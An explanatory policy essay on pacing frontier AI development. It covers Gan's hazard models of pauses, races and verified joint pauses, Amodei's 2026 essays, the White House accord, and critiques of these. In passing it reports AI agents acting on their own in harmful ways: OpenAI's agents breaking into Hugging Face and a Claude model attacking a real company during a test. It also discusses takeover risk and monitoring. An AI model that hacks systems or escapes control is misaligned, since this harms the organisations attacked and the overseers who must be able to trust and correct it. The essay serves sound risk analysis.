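| Cap each company's risk | 1% existential risk a month | The cap depends on assessors' judgment, which companies or a hostile government could influence |

Companies would have to publish the code and results of everything they did with the minimum share set aside for safety research, because regulators would struggle to tell that research from work that makes models stronger. A company that used the share to improve its models would pay the whole cost and give its competitors the benefit. However, companies might keep their best methods out of this research, which would make it less relevant to their real systems.

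The rule about older models would usually let the public use a model before the company could use it for research. This would reverse the usual order and narrow the gap in access that makes a coup easier.

The group considers the risk cap the best option in principle, because it rewards a company for being safe and not just for being slow. But 1 percent a month is a very high limit. It is about 14,000 times the hourly risk that American aviation rules allow, which is a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group accepts that the limit is enormous, and doubts that companies could easily meet even that.

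In the proposals' worked example, companies moving at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at almost everything. The chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that time is 75 percent. With the risk cap, the chance is about 40 percent. The group offers these numbers only for illustration, but Gan's calculations are based on them.

### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

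Gan follows AI through those 18 months. Capability, $F$, runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. In Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the hazard of losing control in any month is

$$\lambda=\left[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}.$$

Here $h(F)$ is the state hazard, the monthly danger of having a model of capability $F$ in use. The step hazard, $k(F)$, is the danger from each unit of capability gained. Capability advances at pace $\dot F$, so the step hazard per month is $k(F)\,\dot F$. The stock of safety knowledge, $S$, reduces both hazards in the same proportion, and adding 0.69 to $S$ halves them.

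Without safety knowledge, the total hazard over the whole period would be

$$H=\int_0^1\frac{h(F)}{\dot F}\,dF+\int_0^1 k(F)\,dF.$$

Halving the pace doubles the first term and leaves the second unchanged, as in the earlier example of a model kept in use for two years. But a slower company has more safety knowledge when it reaches each level. Whether an extra month helps depends on which effect is larger.

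Gan puts a value on one month of waiting:

$$v=mA-w,$$

where $A$ is the total hazard still ahead, $m$ is the safety knowledge gained in the month, and $w$ is the state hazard of the current model. This is close to the reasoning behind Bostrom's timing rule, except that the cost of waiting comes from the AI already in use and not from ordinary deaths. A 75 percent risk corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. At the start, $m$ is 0.086 and $w$ is only 0.002, so a month of waiting reduces the total by about 0.117.

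Waiting becomes less valuable as models improve. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months and better models speed up research. The second half of the capability range therefore takes only the last three months, and it carries three quarters of the danger. After month 15.9, waiting an extra month with the usual amount of safety research does more harm than good, because the current model is already very dangerous and little future hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

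### A year spent on safety first

Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both to cap the monthly hazard and to delay no level of capability by more than 12 months. The cap is 0.0492 for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The limit on delay is meant to keep a foreign rival from taking the lead.

One way to keep both promises is to put all computing power into safety research for a year, then follow the full-speed development path a year late. By then computing power has quadrupled, so the company needs only an eighth of it, instead of half, to keep up the original pace, and the rest can go to safety.

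The table compares this policy with full speed and with a less demanding version. Productivity is the amount of protection that safety research produces, relative to the level Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's example.

| Policy | Productivity | Risk of catastrophe | Customer services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1 | 75% | None |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power on safety | 0.69 | 8% | 13% |
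| The same policy | 1 | 2% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% of computing power on safety | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |

The comparison of 75 percent with 8 is therefore between full speed at normal research productivity and a policy at the lowest research productivity that still allows it to meet both promises. The five-year figures also hide the fact that, under the policy in the second row, customers get nothing for the first 30 months. Companies and their investors seem unlikely to accept that.

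No policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan's fitted value. Without safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the cap, and reducing it to the cap takes about 4.05 units of knowledge. At the fitted value, a company that puts all its computing power into safety gains at most 0.236 units a month, so it needs at least 17.2 months. It has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay, so productivity must be at least 17.2/30, or about 0.57, of the fitted value. Gan's results don't settle whether any policy would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

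The cap alone guarantees much less, because a company could stay just below it for all 30 months and still run a 77 percent risk, slightly more than at full speed. The risk is low in Gan's examples because the hazard stays far below the cap most of the time. A limit on total risk over the period would be better, if assessors could estimate that risk.

These results assume that lessons from early models protect later ones. If instead half the knowledge becomes useless by the end, and safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve, the best time to begin a 12-month pause moves from the start to month 9.2. That is closer to Bostrom's advice to pause once a capable system exists. However, pausing then rather than immediately lowers the risk only slightly, from 30 percent to 27 percent.

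### A pause without any safety research

A pause can reduce risk in Gan's model even if nobody learns anything during it. In one scenario, a company stops all development for the first 12 months and then returns to its normal share of research. Its computing power keeps growing throughout. The pause adds 0.0282 to the total hazard because the first model stays in use for another year, but it reduces later hazard by 0.201. The risk of catastrophe therefore falls from 75 to about 70 percent.

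After a year the company has four times the computing power, which in this model doubles the pace of research. It gets through the remaining levels in about 11 months instead of 18, which lowers the risk because it spends less time with each of the dangerous later models.

A pause reduces the risk only if it starts early. A 12-month pause that starts at month 12.8 breaks even, and any later one increases the risk because the model in use during the pause is more dangerous. If nothing is learned from research, permanent slowdowns do worse than an early pause. In that case, the minimum shares of computing power raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, and the rule about older models raises it by 16.8.

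The result also depends on step hazard staying the same however quickly a company advances. Gan takes this way of counting risk from Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2026), who separate risk that builds up over time from risk that comes with progress. They point out that if danger rises more than in proportion to speed, catching up quickly after a pause could add risk. That seems quite likely in practice, because a company that goes through several generations of models in a few months has little time to test each one, and the incidents at OpenAI showed how easily staff can misread a warning when they are in a hurry to resume work. The figure of 0.201 is therefore better read as an upper estimate of the saving.

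Gan adds a question to their accounting, which is what a regulator can promise before anyone knows how much protection safety research provides.

### Why companies don't slow down by themselves

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan applies the same equation to three companies competing to lead the market. Each puts half of its computing power into stronger models, and together they get through the period in 18 months with a 75 percent risk. Under the common rule that would serve all three best, each would put in 0.06 percent, and the period would take 69 months with a 6 percent risk.

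Each of the three companies in the race counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, because the other two bear the rest, but it keeps the whole advantage of arriving early. It will therefore accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least 0.083, while a reduction of 0.0025 is enough under the common rule. Competition for the market accounts for 0.075 of the difference.

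That breakdown partly reflects how Gan built the model. Gan set the strength of the competition so that companies would put half their computing power into research, and in the model only a strong contest could make them go that fast. The model does show that the companies' impatience and their disregard for one another's risk could not explain such a fast race without the contest.

If every company had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, they would respond by racing harder, and the risk would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to about 4 percent. This is a reason to doubt that audits alone, like those in the White House accord, can substitute for a speed limit.

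An extra year reduces risk far more if companies spend it on safety. If a foreign rival limits the delay to 12 months, the best common rule leaves a 47 percent risk. Spending a year on safety first also delays everything by 12 months, but leaves a 2 percent risk at the same productivity. The two policies differ in when the delay comes and in the share of computing power that goes to safety, which is only 5 percent under the common rule.

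### A rival that keeps going

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a second country that is six months behind the leader and doesn't slow down. It makes progress through its own research and by learning from the leader, for example by copying published methods or training on the outputs of the leader's models. If the leader halts, there is less and less left to copy as the follower gets closer. The time it needs to catch up is

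$$T=\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G}{a}\right),$$

where $G$ is the gap in capability, $a$ is the speed of the follower's own research, and $\delta$ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. This version keeps $a$ constant for simplicity.

The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States and would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Gan fits the model to a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up, which implies that the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader. Nobody has measured that share. If it is much lower, the United States has less than a year to pause. A follower that started six months behind at the same speed as the leader, but learned nothing from it, would catch up in six months.

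The next table shows the risk that either country causes a catastrophe. In the middle column, the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them reaches the final level. In the last column, each country remains dangerous until it reaches that level itself.

| Leader's policy | World risk if the first arrival ends the danger | World risk if both countries have to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
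| Monthly risk cap | 97% | 99% |
| Older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| 5% of computing power for research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |

For the leader alone, the risk falls from 75 percent to 65 percent under the risk cap, and to 68 percent under the rule about older models. But both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when its models are most dangerous. The follower then catches up, and its safety research is only half as productive as the leader's. Both countries then have very dangerous models in use at the same time, and for longer. At full speed, the leader would have finished before the follower got that far.

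This is in tension with the AI Futures Project's reasoning. The Project prefers the risk cap partly because it slows companies late, when each month is most valuable and better AI can help with safety research. It criticises minimum shares of computing power because most of the time they gain comes early. But in Gan's model, early time is what helps when a rival is still racing, because it lets the leader build up safety knowledge before either country has a very dangerous system.

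However, caution raises the world's risk in the table only if the first country to finish can end the danger everywhere. In the last column, the cap makes no visible difference and the rule about older models helps slightly. Gan suggests the winner might end the danger through a "defensive intervention". A country that could shut down its rival's AI would have much the same advantage that the national project seeks, and Barnett and Scher rate that project as a high risk for both war and authoritarian control. So the assumption that makes speed look safer replaces some of the danger of losing control with a danger of concentrated power, which the percentages don't include.

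### How long two countries can pause together

If both countries pause, neither has to worry about the other openly catching up. In the version of the model shown in the middle column, a shared 12-month pause with safety research leaves a 27 percent risk, and a 36-month pause leaves 2.3 percent.

The best-known proposal of this kind is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Its *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments act together. As Gan summarises it, they reach an agreement in 2029, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume in 2040. Each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and research is open to view. *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the plan and published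 in Astral Codex Ten, calls joint regulation with China its linchpin.

Plan A is meant to address more than loss of control. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its authors also want to give governments time to make policy, and to reduce job losses and the concentration of AI power in particular countries and companies. In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, Rodriguez and Cox also list avoiding unprecedented power in a few hands among the plan's aims.

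Either country might cheat on a joint pause, and Gan finds that cheating gets easier the longer the pause lasts, because both countries keep adding chips. If the follower secretly resumes development on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch the halted leader. If it waits a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. The gap in capability stays the same during the pause, but the leader has less time to notice and respond.

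Inspectors therefore have to become quicker, which costs more. In Gan's example, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and a successful secret advance 3.2. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, both countries go back to racing. Cheating doesn't pay as long as they catch it with a probability $p$ such that

$$1.0\,p+3.2\,(1-p)\le 2.5,$$

which requires $p$ to be at least about 32 percent. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating and will not spend more than that on inspections. At the cost Gan assumes, this pays for a high enough chance of detection only while a cheat would need at least 6.89 months to catch up. That condition fails at month 18.9.

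| Change to the example | Pause can hold until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Both countries verifiably match the leader's safety research | Month 25.5 |
| The leader needs a month to restart | Month 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |

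Cheaper inspections extend the agreement most in these examples. At half the cost, the pause holds until month 31.8 of the planned 36, when too little time remains for a cheat to catch up before development resumes. Matching safety research also helps because it makes cooperation safer and so more valuable to both sides. Gan's examples assume that computing power keeps growing, which shortens the time needed to catch up. An agreement that also stopped this growth would remove the cause of the problem.

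The exact number of months matters little because Gan made up the values of cooperating and cheating. Even with a 32 percent chance of detection, a cheat would still succeed 68 percent of the time, so a government might well want much better protection than the minimum that makes cheating unattractive on average.

The example also assumes that a race carries a 40 percent risk, although the same model uses 80 percent elsewhere. At 80 percent, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, so its threat to respond isn't believable. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the agreement becomes possible at month 6.1, but only until month 10.4. Greater danger therefore makes this agreement harder to enforce, even though both countries have more to gain from it.

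Plan A's pause would last five years. It is not directly comparable to the pause in Gan's case, because Gan's countries stop at the beginning of the 18-month period and Plan A stops at the end. Before accounting for any safety knowledge, the state hazard at the end is about 1,200 times as high as at the beginning. A long pause at that level is reasonable only if the preceding years of safety research have been very successful. The AI Futures Project also recognizes that unused computing power could make progress extremely fast if the agreement collapsed. In response, Plan A has each side threaten to destroy the other's computing power, which brings back some of the risk of war that Barnett and Scher see in mutual sabotage.

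A reader of the announcement argued that a government that believed superintelligence was close enough to justify a deal with China would probably take over the AI companies, and complained that the plan doesn't consider this. If the reader is right, an agreement meant to prevent concentrated power could begin with two national projects.

### What the hazard leaves out

Gan's hazard covers only loss of control, and its size is a judgment. Gan notes that other forecasts are much lower, including a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. When Gan lowers the full-speed risk, the required research productivity stays the same, but only because Gan lowers the cap on monthly hazard with it.

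The other two dangers could enter the equation as separate terms. This extension is not in Gan's papers:

$$\lambda_{\text{all}}=\left[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}+b(P)\,e^{-D}+c(G).$$

$P$ is the strongest model that outsiders can use, and $b(P)$ is the state hazard that someone uses it to cause a catastrophe. $D$ represents defences such as software patches and DNA order screening. In the last term, $G$ now stands for the access gap, and $c(G)$ is the monthly hazard that the group uses its advantage to seize power.

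No one has estimated $b$ or $c$, so the equation can't give a best pace, but it does show that knowledge of how to align models, $S$, doesn't reduce misuse of models already in use. Reducing that misuse takes separate work on defences, and the AI Futures Project mentions in a footnote that building safeguards against misuse is another reason to slow down.

The last term could change the ranking of the policies. A pause that puts all computing power into serving customers would close the access gap, as the general pause in training did in the earlier example. Spending a year on safety first widens the gap, because customers lose access for 30 months while the companies go on to build AI that beats top experts at almost everything. The loss of access reduces misuse of hosted models, and the policy has the lowest risk of losing control of any single-country policy Gan tests here. But it would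 leave the companies' leaders with an enormous advantage over everyone else.

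## The 2026 campaign to pace the frontier

In Gan's models, companies slow down enough only under a common rule, because each gains by going faster than the others. During 2026, some heads of AI companies began to ask for such a rule. Amodei began the year by rejecting any substantial slowdown. His change of view is the easiest to trace because he published essays in January, June, September and November as it happened.

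### January: five dangers and little room to slow down

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in a data centre in about 2027. He lists five things that a national security adviser should worry about. The newcomers might have hostile aims of their own, which is loss of control. Terrorists might use them to kill people on a large scale, and a dictator or a company might use them to seize power. Even if they only took part peacefully in the economy, they could cause mass unemployment and concentrate wealth. The fifth worry is the indirect effects of such rapid change, which are hard to predict.

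Amodei thought people should probably worry substantially more about someone seizing power than about individuals and small groups causing destruction. He ranked the Chinese Communist Party as the most serious threat of this kind, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. His main fear about democracies was that a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation, which is close to the fear of Davidson and colleagues. He wanted democracies to use AI for defence, but never for mass propaganda or mass surveillance of their own citizens.

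He also saw that the remedies would conflict. Building AI carefully takes time that democracies may need to stay ahead of authoritarian states. The tools a democracy builds to resist those states could help its own government become a tyranny. Fear of AI-assisted terrorism could lead to a surveillance state, and job losses could make people too angry to deal calmly with anything else.

In January Amodei called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for building it is simple, so if one company held back, others would get there nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would continue, and he saw no way to make them stop. He saw room for only a slight slowdown. Democracies could deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and use part of the resulting lead to build AI more carefully.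 At home he wanted to start with laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and to add stricter rules if the evidence of danger grew stronger.

### From disclosure to a slower pace

By June, after the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview, Amodei no longer thought disclosure was enough, as he wrote in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The paper's legislative framework would also require the leading developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

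Anthropic still argued that month that a pause by one company alone would mainly change who was in the lead. This is a good argument against a long pause, but it allows for short delays, because a company three months ahead could stop for six weeks and still be in front.

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it begins from the companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research, with hard-to-predict effects on the speed of progress. Reece (2026) quotes its claim that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reported that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to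 "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signatories wanted the means to slow AI development if it ever became necessary, but did not call for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their proposal is similar to the off switch that Barnett and Scher want governments to build, except that the aim is to slow progress rather than halt it.

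*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the first day's list of 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter of them anonymous. The number had reached 1,324 when Willison wrote about it, and the names included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to Axios, the signatories accepted that no company could realistically slow down alone, and OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. The statement is good evidence that many people building AI wanted the option of slowing down, but they were hardly defying their employers, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Endorsing it also committed the companies to little, because it requested tools that nobody had yet promised to use.

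The employees had asked for the means to pace automated AI research. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, Gottheimer (2026), one of the statement's supporters in Congress, called more broadly for mandatory rules, especially on national security, critical infrastructure and biosecurity. He based that call on the incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked real organisations on their own.

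### September: two reasons and a plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

The other reason was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei thought that a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His forecast seems to assume that companies' monitoring would not improve much. But his more general point is sound, since the attack did little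 damage partly because the agents' abilities were limited, and those abilities were growing quickly.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such coordination difficult.
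3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

The embedded evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A speed limit would be hard to enforce without them, because outsiders can't see when a company starts using a new model for research. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. In October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, it announced that it had given six METR staff such access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

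Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first proposed one, because nobody could say what they would do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers could learn little from them about how later models might go wrong. Current models can do both, so researchers can study how such problems arise and how to prevent them. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The extra time would also let the public decide how it wants people to use AI.

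This is close to Bostrom's reason for pausing late, once researchers can test a capable system. Gan's results favour slowing down earlier, unless lessons from early models are of little use later. Amodei's comparison of 2023 with 2026 is a reason to think many of those lessons are of little use later, but he doesn't estimate how much protection a year of alignment research would provide.

### November: a separate remedy for each danger

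*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. The risk of misuse depends on the developer's safeguards and tests, while the risk of losing control depends on how carefully the developer trains the model, how well anyone can see what it is doing internally, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

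He still considers a pause in AI development both infeasible and undesirable. He instead proposes legislation for the leading developers with five elements, which Parekh summarises. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and before they released it. Government or licensed private testers could block a release or even internal training. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Finally, companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability levels without matching gains in safety and security.

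The table lists these proposals alongside the remedies in his earlier essays. The last column is an assessment of what a delay adds to each.

| Danger | Main remedies | What delay adds |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Slower growth in capability, embedded evaluators, a wait before a new model helps to build its successor | Time for alignment research and outside checks |
| Misuse | Classifiers, compulsory testing, better security for model weights | Time to finish the safeguards |
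| Authoritarian states gain power | Export controls and a lead for democracies | Uses up the lead, unless those states slow down too |
| A democratic government or a company gains power | Bans on mass surveillance and propaganda, close scrutiny of AI companies | Little, unless legislators use the time |

Anthropic also took several steps on its own, which Amodei calls experiments, not permanent commitments. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety and security. It postponed the main training of its next model from November until at least January. More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who had already moved. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers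 improve.

The postponed training run and the 14-day wait are meant mainly to prevent loss of control, and the release pause is meant to prevent misuse. Investors did not seem alarmed by any of these delays. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, although one morning's trading is weak evidence of what the delays will cost.

### Where the remedies conflict

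The clearest conflict is between slowing down and keeping a lead over China. Amodei himself says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. He hopes to gain an extra year or two, and the lead alone is too short to provide that. China would have to slow down as well, or export controls would have to hold it back much further.

A hypothetical example shows how much of the lead a compulsory wait might use up. Suppose an American company finishes a new frontier model every six months, and its researchers must keep using the previous model during each wait. If the new model would have made them 1.5 times as fast, a 90-day wait sets them back 30 days.

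| Speed of research with the new model | Progress lost in a year with 14-day waits | Progress lost in a year with 90-day waits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | 9 days | 60 days |
| 3 times as fast | 19 days | 120 days |

The 14 days are Anthropic's current rule, and Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law. If a Chinese rival otherwise kept up with the full American pace, the largest slowdown in the table would use up a six-month lead in a year and a half, while the smallest would hardly affect it. The slowdown grows with the amount that AI speeds up research, which is also what makes the wait valuable for safety. A legislature can't avoid the slowdown by waiting until AI research is faster, because the rule would then cause an even larger one.

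Export controls also complicate the search for an agreement, because it is hard to ask a government to cooperate on safety while trying to keep its companies behind. But the controls might make an agreement easier to enforce. In Gan's example, a joint pause can never hold if the follower has as much computing power as the leader, because the follower could catch up too quickly after cheating. Amodei wants both export controls and an agreement, and he welcomed the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is a modest start, but it doesn't require either country to give up its advantage.

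Measures against misuse can increase the concentration of power. While Anthropic withholds a new model from the public, its own researchers can start using it after two weeks to build the next one. Under the AI Futures Project's rule about older models, the public would usually get access first. Embedded evaluators make Anthropic's advantage more visible but don't remove it.

In January, Amodei ranked a seizure of power above small-scale misuse, but the list of risks that opens his September essay names loss of control, misuse and economic disruption, and not a seizure of power. Authoritarian powers appear in the essay mainly as a reason to keep building. That emphasis is understandable in an essay prompted by rogue agents, but it means the plan does the least about the risk of a seizure of power by companies like his own.

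### The White House accord

On September 29, less than three weeks after Amodei's call, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It should also ensure that they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
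- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

These layers address misuse and loss of control fairly directly. They also start during training, so they cover the period when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The board committee might restrain a chief executive who wanted to misuse a model, but a board answers to the company and its owners, not to the public. An outside auditor shown only the company's controls would see much less than an embedded evaluator.

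The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no legal duties for now, but it leaves open turning its measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms of the day as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei credits the accord with advocating steps similar to his first one, and the meetings on standards partly address his second. But the accord doesn't limit the rate of progress, so a company could satisfy all four layers while developing AI at any speed.

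### Who should set the pace

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), which appeared five days after Amodei's September essay, mainly criticizes self-policing. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and that regulation can change the direction a technology takes. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and had described a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf thinks that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, people should respond by no longer entrusting him with so much power.

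Amodei answers part of this in the November essay. He asks for outside testers who can stop his company from training a model, and he wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. He also says that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes through carelessness. A company that only wanted friendly regulation would be unlikely to ask for all of that. Until a law passes, though, Anthropic decides how long its delays last and when its classifiers are good enough, which is the arrangement Karpf objects to.

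A related worry is that coordination will entrench the leading companies. If they all slow down together, each keeps its place, and an agreement among competitors to limit their speed resembles a cartel. Amodei replies that the rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A smaller company could then catch up without paying for auditors and evaluators, so pacing might narrow the gap at first. Entrenchment would become more likely once that company reached the threshold where the rules apply, because the same compliance costs would take a larger share of its revenue. The risk would be lower if governments, rather than the leading companies, set the threshold, and if the rules limited the growth of capabilities without fixing market shares.

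The waiting rule also needs a definition of a "significantly more capable" model. Amodei credits OpenAI with a new metric based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A common metric would make it harder for a company to claim that its new model is only a small update. But training a model to use tools or persist at a task can make it more dangerous while hardly changing how well it predicts text. Evaluators would therefore still have to test what the model can do.

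### Losing to China, or starting a cold war

The Trump administration originally held that slowing down would mean losing to China. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the administration's July 2025 action plan described a race for global dominance that the United States could best win with a hands-off policy. Parekh reports that Washington called the September proposal a hoax, while the heads of several American AI companies supported it within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of those companies, disagreed with them.

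According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China, including three bills to tighten controls on chips, and that its advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. This argument is convincing for a delay of a few weeks, but for the year or two that Amodei would like, it depends on whether the controls work.

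The answer also depends on which danger is greatest. Someone who fears a Chinese dictatorship armed with AI has good reason to protect the lead. But if the main danger is that nobody can control the system, as Barnett and Scher believe, building it first doesn't protect anyone.

China makes the opposite objection, that the plan is a Cold War tactic. The Decoder had made a similar criticism of the June essay, in which Amodei presents cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that uses supply chains and export controls to shut out autocracies. The charge fairly describes the export controls, which are meant to keep China behind, but it is less fair to the rest of the plan. In January Amodei doubted that most international cooperation on AI could work, with biological weapons as a possible exception because even dictatorships don't want bioterrorism. Since September he has sought coordination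 with China on AI safety more broadly. No government wants AI agents to attack its networks, so the two countries could share information about such incidents even while they compete for chips.

### Too weak, or aimed at the wrong bottleneck

Mowshowitz objects that the plan requires too little. He supports Amodei's positions on state law and liability but thinks Anthropic's best practices are still woefully inadequate. He says Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptably small. He also argues that Anthropic races toward superintelligence so that it can set a good example as a leader, but that this pushes others to go faster too. Amodei acknowledges this tension, but replies that rivals copy a leader's practices more readily, and that a company known for a responsible practice attracts staff its competitors also want.

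The record of 2026 supports Mowshowitz on the length of the delay. Claude Opus 4.7 was in public use for about two months before Anthropic discovered that it had attacked a real company during a test. A 14-day wait would have ended well before then. Embedded evaluators might have found the problem sooner, which suggests that a wait does little good unless someone uses it to search the records. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would be a more serious test, but at the end of November his proposals were still an early outline. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and may be more receptive, though a bill would normally need Trump's signature.

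In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence. They call for institutional reform and consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

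The earlier cases give them a good deal of support. Open-source maintainers could not keep up with the flaws Mythos Preview found, and DNA suppliers still had no general duty to screen orders. Resilience also helped against loss of control in July, when Hugging Face noticed the break-in and locked out the remaining agents before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible. Stronger courts and legislatures would make a seizure of power harder, whoever attempted it.

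Resilience is less useful while a danger is still inside one company. Hospitals and courts can't prepare for a model they don't know exists, and slow adoption by the rest of the economy doesn't slow a company that uses AI on its own research. Embedded evaluators and waiting periods are better suited to that problem. Most defences outside the company take years to build, so building them is another good use of the time Amodei wants to gain. A law that made developers wait 60 days would do much less to prevent misuse if it didn't also fund software repairs or DNA screening.
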